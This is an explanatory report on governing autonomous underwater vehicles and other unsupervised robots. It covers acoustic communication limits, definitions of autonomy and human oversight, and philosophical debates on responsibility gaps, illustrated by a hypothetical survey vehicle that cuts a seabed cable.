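# When full autonomy is responsible: governing underwater and other unsupervised robots

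## Why some robots work unsupervised, and what full autonomy means

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) is an uncrewed, untethered robot that carries out an underwater mission under its own control. A crew on a ship or quay loads the mission, puts the vehicle in the water and collects it hours or days later, or months later for a few designs. Much of that time is unsupervised operation, a period in which no human can observe the robot and intervene in time to change what it does.

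Mars rovers and inspection machines deep inside flooded tunnels also work this way. Underwater vehicles are the clearest case because the cause is the physics of seawater, which money and better software do little to change. Their operators have to settle which decisions a machine may make when no person can overrule it, and who is responsible for the results. Operators on land can often put these questions off. The answers depend on what "autonomous" means, and engineers, navies and philosophers use the word for rather different things.

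### What the vehicles do

The remotely operated vehicle (ROV), which predates the AUV, is connected to a ship by a cable that carries power down and video up, and a pilot on the ship steers it in real time. Removing the cable lets a vehicle travel farther, but without a pilot. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (Xu, Irigoien and Alouini, 2024) therefore assigns ROVs the jobs that need precise handling and AUVs the jobs that cover ground, such as mapping the seabed, inspecting pipelines and cables, sampling water and searching for mines. Small AUVs run for hours and large ones for days. Gliders, a type of AUV without a propeller, sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, and small wings turn the vertical motion into forward motion. They travel at only 0.25 to 0.5 metres per second, but they can keep going for weeks or months and cover thousands of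 kilometres on one battery charge.

Navies own most of the large vehicles and use them to survey terrain and look for submarines. They also hunt mines with smaller ones. SeeByte (2020), a company that writes software for these vehicles, called the AUV the tool of choice for mine work in shallow water. Mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz made headlines in 2026. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes the American effort, and *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Britain sent a new underwater mine disposal system aboard the support ship RFA Lyme Bay.

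Scientists send the vehicles to places where a ship cannot follow. Deep Venture, which the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution built with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, is rated to 11,000 metres, enough for the deepest trench on Earth, according to Ocean News & Technology's *Deep Venture AUV Reaches Full Ocean Depth In WHOI-JPL Collaboration* (2026). The University of Gothenburg's vehicle Ran worked under the floating ice shelves of West Antarctica. In 2022 its team sent it beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf, where it travelled more than 1,000 km over 27 days and reached 17 km into the cavity beneath the ice, according to the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration. In SciTechDaily's *Revolutionary Submarine Mysteriously Disappears Without a Trace*, the oceanographer Anna Wåhlin describes it leaving for more than 24 hours at a time without communication. Ran did not return in January 2024.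 University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* gives winter 2026/2027 as the delivery date for its successor, Ran II.

### Radio, light and sound in seawater

Radio fails first. Dissolved salt makes seawater a conductor, and a conductor drains energy from any electromagnetic wave that passes through it. Physicists measure the loss by the skin depth, which the textbook *Introduction to Electromagnetic Theory and the Physics of Conducting Solids* (2017) defines as the distance over which the amplitude of the wave falls to 1/e of its starting value, a little over a third. In a good conductor the skin depth is

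$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi f \mu \sigma}}$$

where *f* is the frequency in hertz, *μ* the magnetic permeability (for water about 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre) and *σ* the conductivity. Smolyaninov (2021), in *Surface Electromagnetic Waves at Gradual Interfaces Between Lossy Media*, takes 4 siemens per metre as the usual value for seawater. At 10 kHz, a very low radio frequency, the formula then gives about 2.5 metres. Every further 2.5 metres costs the same factor again, so at a depth of 25 metres about one part in 22,000 of the amplitude remains. Higher frequencies do worse. At 1 GHz, in the range that mobile phones use, *Cellular Communications in Ocean Waves for Maritime Internet of Things* (2020) puts the penetration depth at one centimetre.

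Lower frequencies travel farther through seawater. From 1989 to 2004 the US Navy sent signals to submerged submarines at 76 Hz, where the formula gives about 29 metres. The system needed huge antennas on land and was so slow that it could carry only short coded messages. A robot a few metres long has no room for such a transmitter, so it could not reply.

Researchers are looking for better ways to communicate underwater and through ice. Smolyaninov's simulations suggest that a 10 kHz wave could travel along the boundary between water and a sandy seabed and remain readable about 500 metres away. Gaines (2026), in *Researchers tune into Arctic under-ice sounds and test through-ice communication*, describes a trial in Alaska of a prototype modem that sends data magnetically through lagoon ice. According to Xu and colleagues, blue-green light can carry 10 megabits per second over about 100 metres,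 though only in clear water. All of these methods help a vehicle that is already close to a receiver.

Over longer distances, underwater robots have to communicate by sound. Acoustic links can span tens of kilometres, and *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) gives their usual capacity as 1 to 10 kilobits per second. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a question from an operator 15 km away takes 10 seconds to reach the vehicle, and the answer takes at least 10 more to come back. At 5 kilobits per second, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 27 minutes to send. Working equipment can be even slower. The small research fleet in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) exchanges 30 bytes every 4 seconds, so the same photograph would take about 37 hours.

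Whether a person can supervise a particular act comes down to a sum. Suppose the vehicle sends *b* bits of evidence over a distance *d*, waits while a person thinks for a time *t*, and then receives a short answer. The exchange takes about

$$T = \frac{2d}{v} + \frac{b}{R} + t$$

where *v* is the speed of sound in water and *R* the data rate. If the act can wait that long, a person can approve or forbid it. A vehicle hovering beside a valve can perhaps afford half an hour. A vehicle about to run into a cable at 2 metres per second will have covered 40 metres in the 20 seconds of travel time alone. The same vehicle on the same afternoon can be open to supervision for one act and closed to it for another.

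The middle term, *b/R*, usually dominates, so engineers try to shrink *b*. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (Khalil, Jehangir and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that replace the raw data with a description, such as the type of defect, its position and a confidence score. A 200-byte description takes about a third of a second to send at 5 kilobits per second. This makes it practical to consult a person again, but someone who approves an action based on the label "corrosion, severe, 0.9" is relying on the machine's interpretation of a picture they have not seen. Khalil and colleagues warn that compression can discard details that turn out to matter, and that a receiver that rebuilds an image from a description can produce something plausible but wrong.

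A command to stop the vehicle takes far fewer bits than the data needed to understand what it is doing. Operators of the small fleet can already send an acoustic command to abort a mission, but they have little information to help them decide whether to send it, and acoustic messages do not always arrive.

AUVs are usually compared with Mars rovers, but an AUV can be harder to supervise even though its signals arrive much sooner. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel the roughly 55 to 400 million km to Mars, many times longer than sound takes to cross 15 km of sea. However, a rover has contact with Earth on a known timetable, can send back large images, and generally stays where it is if it stops, which gives its team time to think. An AUV that stops its motor drifts with the current, and under ice it cannot surface to communicate. Ran's team heard nothing for a day at a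 time, so the few seconds that sound takes to travel 17 km did not matter.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Usage varies, but a common ordering goes from automatic to automated to autonomous. An automatic device gives a fixed response to a trigger, like a ballast weight that drops off at a set depth. An automated system follows a prewritten program with branches for the events its programmers foresaw. An autonomous system has a goal and chooses its actions based on what it senses, including actions that nobody listed in advance. The boundary between automated and autonomous is blurry, since a vehicle that follows a list of waypoints and swerves around a rock is doing a bit of both.

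Official definitions of autonomy differ, and the human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen compares several of them (Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*). NATO's requires a system to work towards desired goals without outside intervention, within parameters set by its programming, using acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of its situation. Schraagen points out that if stored specifications count as "acquired knowledge", some ship-defence guns from the 1970s meet this definition, although they contain no artificial intelligence. The engineer David Kaber's stricter framework requires a machine to be viable (able to keep its basic functions going in its environment), independent of help from others, and self-governing (free to set its own goals and strategy). Kaber calls a machine that lacks any of the three automated, and he considers "semi-autonomous" a misnomer. Hardly any vehicle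 now at sea is autonomous by his standard.

In moral philosophy, autonomy means something stronger and is a basis of personhood and responsibility. In robotics, as Müller (2020) explains in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, autonomy is a matter of degree and is relative to human control. A robot can have a great deal of this technical autonomy without being responsible for anything, because responsibility requires the stronger kind. An engineer who describes an AUV as fully autonomous is therefore making no claim about whether it could deserve blame.

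In this report, a machine has full autonomy over a function if it makes every decision in that function during a mission without human approval, and nobody can veto those decisions. The machine doesn't need to be intelligent or choose its own goals. A simple program that fires a release mechanism qualifies if nobody can intervene.

### Where the human stands

A second set of terms describes the person's role rather than the machine. With a human *in* the loop, the machine cannot complete an action until someone approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can veto its actions. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can approve or veto what the machine does.

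The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses these categories, plus one for direct human control. It counts spam filters and automated credit decisions as systems that act by themselves under human oversight, provided people can override the decisions afterwards. If they cannot, the system counts as out of the loop. A clerk can reconsider a wrongly rejected loan application, and an analyst can correct a mislabelled sonar image once the vehicle is on deck. But overriding a decision afterwards cannot mend a cut cable, so for acts like that a human is on the loop only if they can veto the act beforehand.

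Distance can change which of these categories a robot falls into. Suppose a vehicle announces each intended act by acoustic modem, waits a minute and goes ahead unless it hears an objection. When the vehicle is two kilometres from the ship, its operator is on the loop. If it passes behind a ridge that blocks the sound, the operator is out of the loop, even though the software hasn't changed. A designer who wants a person to keep a say in a decision can either have the person make it before launch or program the vehicle to postpone it until contact resumes. Treating silence as consent is risky underwater, because silence may only mean that a message was lost.

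The European Union's expert group on AI added a broader phrase in 2019, human in *command*, for the power to oversee a system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. People keep this power when they lose the communication link to a vehicle, because they exercise most of it on land. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* (2024) notes that even fully autonomous vehicles rely on people for mission planning, monitoring and intervention. Of the three, only planning doesn't require the vehicle to be in range. But people can have command in this sense without influencing any particular act, so it is not a substitute for a veto.

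### Why one overall level misleads

Regulators and engineers have often tried to put all this on a single scale. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, used four degrees when it began reviewing its rules for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) in 2018:

1. a ship with automated processes and decision support, whose crew is on board and ready to take control;
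2. a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board;
3. a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board;
4. a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The degrees are now mainly of historical interest, and the IMO's later MASS Code has its own definition. They still show the weakness of measuring two things with one number. The second and third degrees differ in where the people are, while the fourth differs in who decides. The IMO acknowledged that a ship might pass through several degrees in a single voyage.

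Scales for robots have similar trouble. *A Review* (2021), a survey of robotics for offshore wind farms, uses a scale from level 0, where a person drives the machine, to level 5, "full and trusted autonomy", where a person assigns a mission and the robot ensures that it succeeds safely. The top level combines who decides, how well the machine performs and whether people trust it. A machine can make its own decisions without performing well, and that is the dangerous case. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) applies three established scales to the same imagined AUVs and encounters a different problem. On such a measure, a vehicle with an excellent link to a human adviser would show the same capabilities as one that manages alone. That is reasonable for someone buying a survey, but it doesn't show whether a person could have stopped the vehicle.

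*Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) quotes a US Defense Department task force that reviewed the many studies of autonomy levels the department had paid for and found them "not particularly helpful". The task force objected that the levels suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, and that they focus attention on the machine rather than the people working with it.

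The alternative is to assess autonomy separately for each function. Without human control, a vehicle might hold its depth and heading against the current, choose where to go next, or do something irreversible, such as cutting, injecting, releasing or detonating. A person can sensibly allow the first, restrict the second and forbid the third on the same vehicle during the same dive. A single rating such as "level 4" would not show these differences.

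Some engineers already divide the work in this way. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), from NATO's maritime research centre, assess separately how large language models could help with each layer of an underwater mission. They consider current models unsuitable for control and safety, which need very high reliability and predictable behaviour. They would accept a model for comparing alternative plans if a human reviews the result, and they see the strongest case for using one in diagnosing faults and explaining logs to operators. In *Advancing Shared and Multi-Agent Autonomy in Underwater Missions*, Grimaldi, Cernicchiaro and colleagues (2025) apply the division to individual objects. In their simulation, one AUV surveys the seabed and another has a robotic arm. The surveying vehicle navigates by itself and classifies the objects it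 recognises. When it can't identify something, it either asks a person or calls the second vehicle over for another look. This requires a working communications link whenever the vehicle is unsure, which the simulation provides through short-range light signals and a docking station.

### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen proposes a way to resolve the dispute over definitions. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people are rational only within limits, because the world is too complicated for them, so they build a simplified model of it and reason sensibly within that model. Schraagen argues that machines are similarly limited. A system's capacity for viability, independence and self-governance is very small compared with the variety of environments it would have to cope with, so it behaves autonomously only with regard to a simplified model of its situation. Kaber would call such a machine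 "automated" rather than autonomous, but Schraagen calls its autonomy bounded and holds that all existing systems are like this.

People set the robot's bounds. Schraagen separates *platform autonomy*, what the machine does by itself once under way, from *mission autonomy*, what it should do and within which constraints. Mission autonomy belongs to humans, and is shared among designers, testers, lawyers, planners and the commander who gives the order. Anyone who looks only at the moment when the machine acts will miss most of the human control.

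Morpheus, a small AUV with fins that change shape, is a working example of this. According to *Morpheus* (2022), its operators set limits before launch, including a maximum depth, a minimum battery voltage and an end time. A supervising program gives the navigation software unrestricted control of the vehicle within those limits, but only for the set period. If the vehicle breaks a limit, the program switches to a safe mode that depends on which limit it broke.

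If all autonomy is bounded, calling a system's autonomy "bounded" does not distinguish it from any other. Schraagen more or less accepts this, and would rather compare how systems get their bounds than sort them into kinds. A more serious problem is that some bounds leave much more for the software to decide than others. "Never go below 200 metres" fixes the depth limit whatever the vehicle meets, but "Inject crown-of-thorns starfish" leaves the software to judge each time whether a shape on the coral is one. Schraagen, discussing weapons, counts programming a class of targets as human control, and concludes that the step from one chosen target to a class of targets is smaller than the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz had claimed. For a machine that nobody can reach, Scharre and Horowitz seem to be right. The person who chose the class will not see its members, and if the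 software misidentifies the first one, nobody can stop it from making the same mistake again.

### Three robots

Three robots show how the definitions work in practice: a glider that measures ocean temperature, a survey AUV that follows waypoints, and COTSbot, a reef robot from the Queensland University of Technology. COTSbot recognises crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and injects them with a lethal dose of bile salts. For this example, its operators are assumed to let it inject without asking. Whether they were right to do so is discussed later.

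| Function | Glider | Waypoint survey vehicle | Starfish robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and depth | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Choice of route | People, who can revise it at each surfacing | People, before launch | People choose the area, vehicle searches it |
| Identifying what it finds | People, from the data | People, usually after recovery | Vehicle |
| Irreversible act | None intended | None intended | Vehicle, for every injection |

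The glider spends the most time away from people but makes the fewest decisions. It sinks and rises without supervision, then surfaces, sends its data by satellite and receives new instructions. In October 2025, Teledyne Marine and Rutgers University launched one to travel around the world, and Marine Technology News' *AI is Boosting Operational Autonomy* (2025) noted that it would need navigational adjustments on the way. Judged function by function, the glider has full autonomy over its steering between surfacings, while people control the route, even though an uncrewed machine circling the globe looks like a candidate for degree four on the IMO's old scale.

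The survey vehicle is mostly automated. In SeeByte's description of the routine, an operator runs checks, loads a list of waypoints and launches the vehicle, which visits each point in turn and then goes to an agreed place for recovery. Under an ice shelf, this becomes an extreme case of unsupervised operation, but the vehicle still decides very little unless something goes wrong. SeeByte concedes that an operator cannot know in advance everything that might happen on a long mission, and when a sensor fails 17 km inside a cavity, the vehicle has to respond. Its emergency program is therefore the one function in which it is fully autonomous and the stakes are high. Marine Technology News reports that Ran II will have more robust decision support for such emergencies.

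The starfish robot would rank lowest on most scales. It works on shallow reefs, close to a boat, for hours at a time. Its operators could stay in contact with it through a cable or a floating antenna, so leaving it unsupervised is largely a choice. But it is the only one of the three that identifies a living thing and kills it, and if it picks the wrong animal, the animal will be dead before anyone looks at the photograph.

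## The responsibility gap: who can be blamed when nobody was in control

When a starfish robot injects the wrong animal, its operators are probably in a boat nearby and the loss is one animal. Blame is harder to assign when the damage is expensive, the victim is a stranger, and the people in charge are far away and out of contact.

In a hypothetical case, a company sends an AUV to survey a stretch of seabed for ten days without contact. About ten times a day, the vehicle lands and pushes a tube into the sediment to collect a sample. Before each landing, a classifier, a program trained on thousands of labelled sonar images, checks whether the ground below is clear. On the seventh day, the classifier misclassifies a half-buried telecommunications cable as a ridge of sand. The vehicle lands, drives the tube through the cable and continues its survey. An island loses its internet connection,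 and the company finds out why three days later, when it reads the vehicle's logs.

Five parties contributed to this. A designer built the vehicle and decided which actions the classifier's outputs could trigger. A trainer taught the classifier. A mission planner chose the area and route, an operator launched the vehicle, and the owner paid for everything and gave the order. The islanders and the cable company will want to know which of the five to blame. Philosophers call a case a responsibility gap when blame seems due but nobody meets the conditions for it.

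### Matthias's argument from control

The term goes back to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who that is. An operator who uses the machine as described takes over control of it, and the maker answers for anything the manual did not predict.
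3. A machine that learns upsets this arrangement, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. The machine itself cannot bear the blame.
5. So nobody can, and a society must either do without such machines or live with the gap.

Matthias uses a candle to illustrate how we ordinarily assign blame. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly has only themselves to blame, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is at fault.

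The example closest to the cable is a Mars rover. A technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole. Matthias considers this nobody's fault, an accident whose cost society absorbs. In a second version, the rover has a program that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard the going was, and avoids ground that looks similar to the bad stretches. This rover also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the rover gathered the misleading data after it reached Mars.

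Matthias's argument applies in full to the cable case only if the classifier kept learning at sea. If the trainer froze it before launch, the program that failed on day seven is the same one the trainer could have tested in harbour. Matthias grants that people can probe a trained network with test patterns, although they cannot read what it has stored. If the classifier kept learning at sea, the program running on day seven was one that nobody had tested. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and its maker must allow them.

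The two conditions, control and foresight, also give different results for different parties.

| Party | What they controlled | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Whether a "clear" verdict is enough to permit a landing, and whether the classifier keeps learning at sea | That any classifier sometimes errs |
| Trainer | The training images, the tests, and the balance between false alarms and missed cables | The miss rate in tests, and that it could be worse on unfamiliar seabed |
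| Mission planner | The area, the route, and where the vehicle may land | Cables on the chart, and the likely type of seabed |
| Operator | Checks, launch and recovery, with nothing in between | Only what the trainer and planner passed on |
| Owner | Whether to use the vehicle at all, and how much time and money the others had | That a vehicle making many landings will sooner or later hit something |

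Nobody in the table controlled the landing on day seven or could have predicted it, so by Matthias's standard none of the five is responsible for it. But some of them made decisions that bear directly on it, such as how the trainer balanced false alarms against misses. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer whose makers accepted more false alarms so that it would hardly ever miss a tumour, and concludes that they did the best they could. A trainer can tune a seabed classifier the same way, though this would mean fewer samples. If this trainer tuned it the other way because the client wanted more samples, a person made that decision on land with plenty of time to think.

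### Sparrow's elimination

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering each candidate for blame in turn. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death.

The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong target, because whoever deploys it anyway accepts the risk. They are also not to blame if the machine learns from experience and makes choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders long-range artillery to fire knows that some shells will miss and is responsible for those too. Sparrow thinks the comparison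 may hold as long as "autonomous" only means "hard to predict". But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be blamed for a decision that someone or something else made. That leaves the machine itself, which Sparrow argues cannot be punished because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make too many of their own decisions for a commander to control them and understand too little to deserve punishment. He puts the weapons of 2007 below this middle zone, in the same class as artillery. An AUV with an image classifier belongs in that class too, since it has nothing like purposes of its own. Sparrow says that if anyone is responsible for what things in that class do, it is the person who put them where they did the damage. In the cable case, the search for someone to blame therefore stops at the people who ordered the dive, before it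 reaches the machine.

The trainer is responsible for the risk that the classifier misses cables unless they warn the owner how often it does, in which case the owner takes on that responsibility.

### Blame for the launch

Although nobody chose the landing, somebody decided to launch the vehicle knowing that it would make decisions no one could check. Matthias partly anticipates this objection. In one footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling a self-learning lift without proper warnings. In another, he accepts that people can predict such machines statistically, but denies that this helps, because a statistical prediction doesn't rule out error.

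That is too quick. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend does not know whether a car is coming, and deserves blame because of the odds. The odds for the AUV are easy to work out. If a fraction *p* of landing sites has a cable underneath, and the classifier misses a fraction *m* of cables, the chance of at least one strike in *n* independent landings is

$$P = 1 - (1 - pm)^n$$

Suppose one site in 200 has a cable (*p*), the classifier misses one cable in ten (*m*), and the vehicle lands 100 times. The chance of a strike is then about 5 per cent, so an owner who runs such a mission every month would cut a cable about once every 20 months on average. These figures are invented, but a trainer can measure *m* and a planner can estimate *p* from a chart. An owner who launches without asking for them is careless, and one who launches after reading them has made a choice that other people can judge.

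Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, answers the broadest form of the objection, that building any highly autonomous machine is reckless. Danaher replies that nobody treats the makers of other useful devices that way, and that it would be unfair to blame people for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. Both are good arguments against a blanket rule, but they do little to excuse the survey company, because a classifier that misses one in ten can be expected to miss a cable now and then.

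Danaher's reply would better suit a stranger failure. Suppose the classifier keeps learning at sea, and the vehicle lies steadier in a current when it rests against a cable. It records these as good landings and starts to steer towards cables. Measuring the miss rate in harbour would not have revealed this. But the designer who let the program rewrite itself unsupervised for ten days could have foreseen that it would develop some new behaviour, and could have switched the learning off.

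### Blaming the machine

The least disputed of Matthias's premises is that a machine cannot bear blame. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it, and argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. Danaher adds that culpability requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and doubts that a program has the mental states these involve.

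Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the judgment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) discuss this arrangement in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* and suggest that courts could treat some AI agents similarly. But the arrangement exists because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the ship is guilty. Selling a captured AUV might pay for part of a cable repair, but it would not give the islanders a culprit, and in this case the owner is easy to find anyway.

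People sometimes blame robots. Danaher cites a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. Danaher warns that a company could design robots that attract blame the company deserves.

### More than one gap

All of this concerns blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that blame is only one of the things that can go missing. They distinguish four:

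- Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and depends on intention, knowledge or control. This is the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe.
- Moral accountability is a person's duty to explain their reasons and actions to others. The trainer may be unable to tell the cable company why the classifier took this cable for sand, just as a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis that came from a neural network.
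- Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. A government agency that commissioned the survey would fall short if its contractor refused to disclose how the classifier works.
- Active responsibility looks forward. It is the duty to prevent harm and to promote shared goals, and it lapses when people do not realise that the duty is theirs, or lack the ability or the will to carry it out.

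The last of these probably explains more cut cables than the other three. A trainer may assume that avoiding cables is the planner's job, while the planner assumes that the classifier handles it. They could both correct this misunderstanding before launch, but nobody can resolve the question of blame on day seven.

Accountability is especially difficult at sea because the vehicle's own records may be the only evidence of what happened. If the vehicle disappears, as Ran did under the ice, the explanation is lost with it. A designer who leaves out a good log, or stores the only copy on board, makes it harder for anyone to explain later what happened.

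Danaher's retribution gap concerns victims' desire to see someone punished. Danaher cites experiments by Carlsmith and Darley suggesting that people punish in proportion to wrongdoing and blameworthiness, even when they claim to favour deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. If neither the robot nor its makers deserve it, that desire goes unmet. Insurance, or liability without proof of fault, can compensate the cable company, but neither identifies anyone who deserves punishment.

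Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution has no complaint, since no guilty person escapes. The worry is that people will settle for a scapegoat. If a vehicle cuts a cable, the scapegoat would most likely be the operator, who touched the vehicle last and, of all the parties in the table, knew and controlled the least. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) responds with a debunking argument, which tries to undermine the intuitions behind the desire to punish by explaining where they come from. If the argument works, people have less reason to trust that desire, though they would presumably still feel it.

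### Accepting blame in advance, or sharing it

One way to fill a responsibility gap is for somebody to accept the blame beforehand. Danaher discusses a proposal to apply the military doctrine of command responsibility to companies that release autonomous robots, so that their senior managers answer for what the robots do. Knowing this gives the managers a reason to be careful and makes it fairer to blame them afterwards. Danaher warns that such a doctrine can clash with people's sense of who deserves punishment. Sparrow's objection to blaming the commanding officer also applies, since the managers did not control what the robot did. These worries matter more in a war crimes trial than within a company. The owner of the survey AUV sent it out for profit and could have declined to, so it is hard to call it unjust if the owner has to pay for repairs and give an uncomfortable explanation.

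The philosopher Trystan Goetze proposes that people take responsibility for such systems even when they were not at fault. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) describes this as vicarious responsibility based on "moral entanglement". Responsibility is vicarious when one party answers for what another did, as parents do for a small child. The proposal could oblige the designer and trainer to explain the accident and help put it right, which would fill the gap in accountability even if nobody is culpable.

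Kiener (2025), by contrast, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with numerous agents responsible for the same harm, and the table of the five parties gives this some support. Danaher doubts that the shares are large enough. In a big team no one controls the finished robot, so each member bears only a small share of the blame, which does not match the gravity of the harm. The group cannot always be blamed collectively either. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that the people who develop an AI system have only the machine in common, and that they leave and change roles too often to be held responsible as a single body. That may be true of the designer and the trainer, who might never have met, but it is much less true of the survey company, which has employees, managers and a signed mission order.

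For an AUV owner, the most worrying responsibility gap still arises when several people share responsibility, and it can happen even if the machine does not learn. Suppose an AUV cuts a cable after the trainer tested it on rather few images of half-buried cables, the planner used last year's chart, and the operator skimmed a warning in the software notes. Each lapse is minor, and the accident would not have happened without all three. If each person is blamed in proportion to their lapse, the total blame is far less than the damage seems to call for. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies and corporations produced it long before AI did. An owner can limit it by naming one person, before launch, who must answer for the whole dive. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the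 Maritime Domain*, call meaningful human control the only answer to responsibility gaps so far, and say it is hard to apply underwater. Naming a person ashore is at least a partial answer, and it does not require a communications link.

### Denying the gap, and welcoming it

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but see little to worry about, and those who do worry. Tigard (2020) is in the first group, and argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technology.

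It is unclear what evidence could settle this. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the disagreement to an older one about the reactive attitudes, meaning resentment, gratitude and other feelings people have in response to how others treat them. If these feelings are fitting only towards someone who already meets the conditions of control and foresight, Matthias could be right even if everyone blamed the owner. But there is no gap if the practice of blaming and answering is what makes people responsible, and AUV owners answering for their vehicles is a settled practice. Until that practice exists, the cable company still does not know whom to call, even if practices of responsibility are flexible in principle.

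Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that culpability gaps exist but deny that they are a moral problem. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report the argument, bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would ask makers of AI to keep the risk of failure as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the point in dispute, which is whether anyone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI as engineers do for bridges. A trainer deciding how many images of half-buried cables are enough might well find no agreed number.

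The comparison with bridges is partly right. Suppose the trainer tested thoroughly and disclosed the results, and the planner kept the vehicle well away from every cable's charted position, but a trawler had dragged one cable out of place the week before. If the vehicle cuts that cable, it is bad luck and nobody is to blame, even if someone seemed to be before the facts came out.

Danaher later went further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some gaps are welcome. People often face tragic choices, in which every option sacrifices something that matters morally. They cope by pretending that the choice was not tragic, by handing it to somebody else, or by making it themselves and living with the burden. Autonomous machines make it easier to hand the choice over, but only if people accept that sometimes nobody is then responsible. This might apply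 to a rescue robot that can reach only one of two trapped divers. It doesn't help with the cable, because the vehicle faced no dilemma and just got a fact wrong. Welcoming a gap there would relieve the trainer and the planner of a burden that they can reasonably carry.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to settle the matter with mathematics. They model people and AI systems that act on one another, and lay down four axioms for dividing responsibility for any type of outcome among them:

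1. Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
2. Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and machines, each influencing the next. It measures a machine's autonomy as the product of two fractions, one for how much of its action falls outside human approval and one for how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the smallest such product among the machines in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that certain outcomes arise only from the loop as a whole, and that no member can foresee these with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of *k* members the shares can therefore total at most *k*(1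 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the axioms contradict one another whenever

$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

where *k* is the size of the smallest such loop. This threshold is the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. In an invented trading firm with a loop of three, Λ is 0.621 and the shares can total 1.137, which is just enough. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits and oversight boards cannot recover it unless they also reduce the machines' autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga ran the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found the predicted threshold. They note that this tests the model's consistency and leaves open whether it fits real systems.

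The survey AUV does not meet the theorem's main condition, because for ten days influence runs only from the people who prepared the mission to the vehicle. Without a loop of influence, the impossibility result does not apply, however autonomous the vehicle is. A loop does form over a longer period if the trainer retrains the classifier on images from each mission. Tibebu and Shemtaga would say that a legitimate division of responsibility exists within a single dive with one owner and one mission order.

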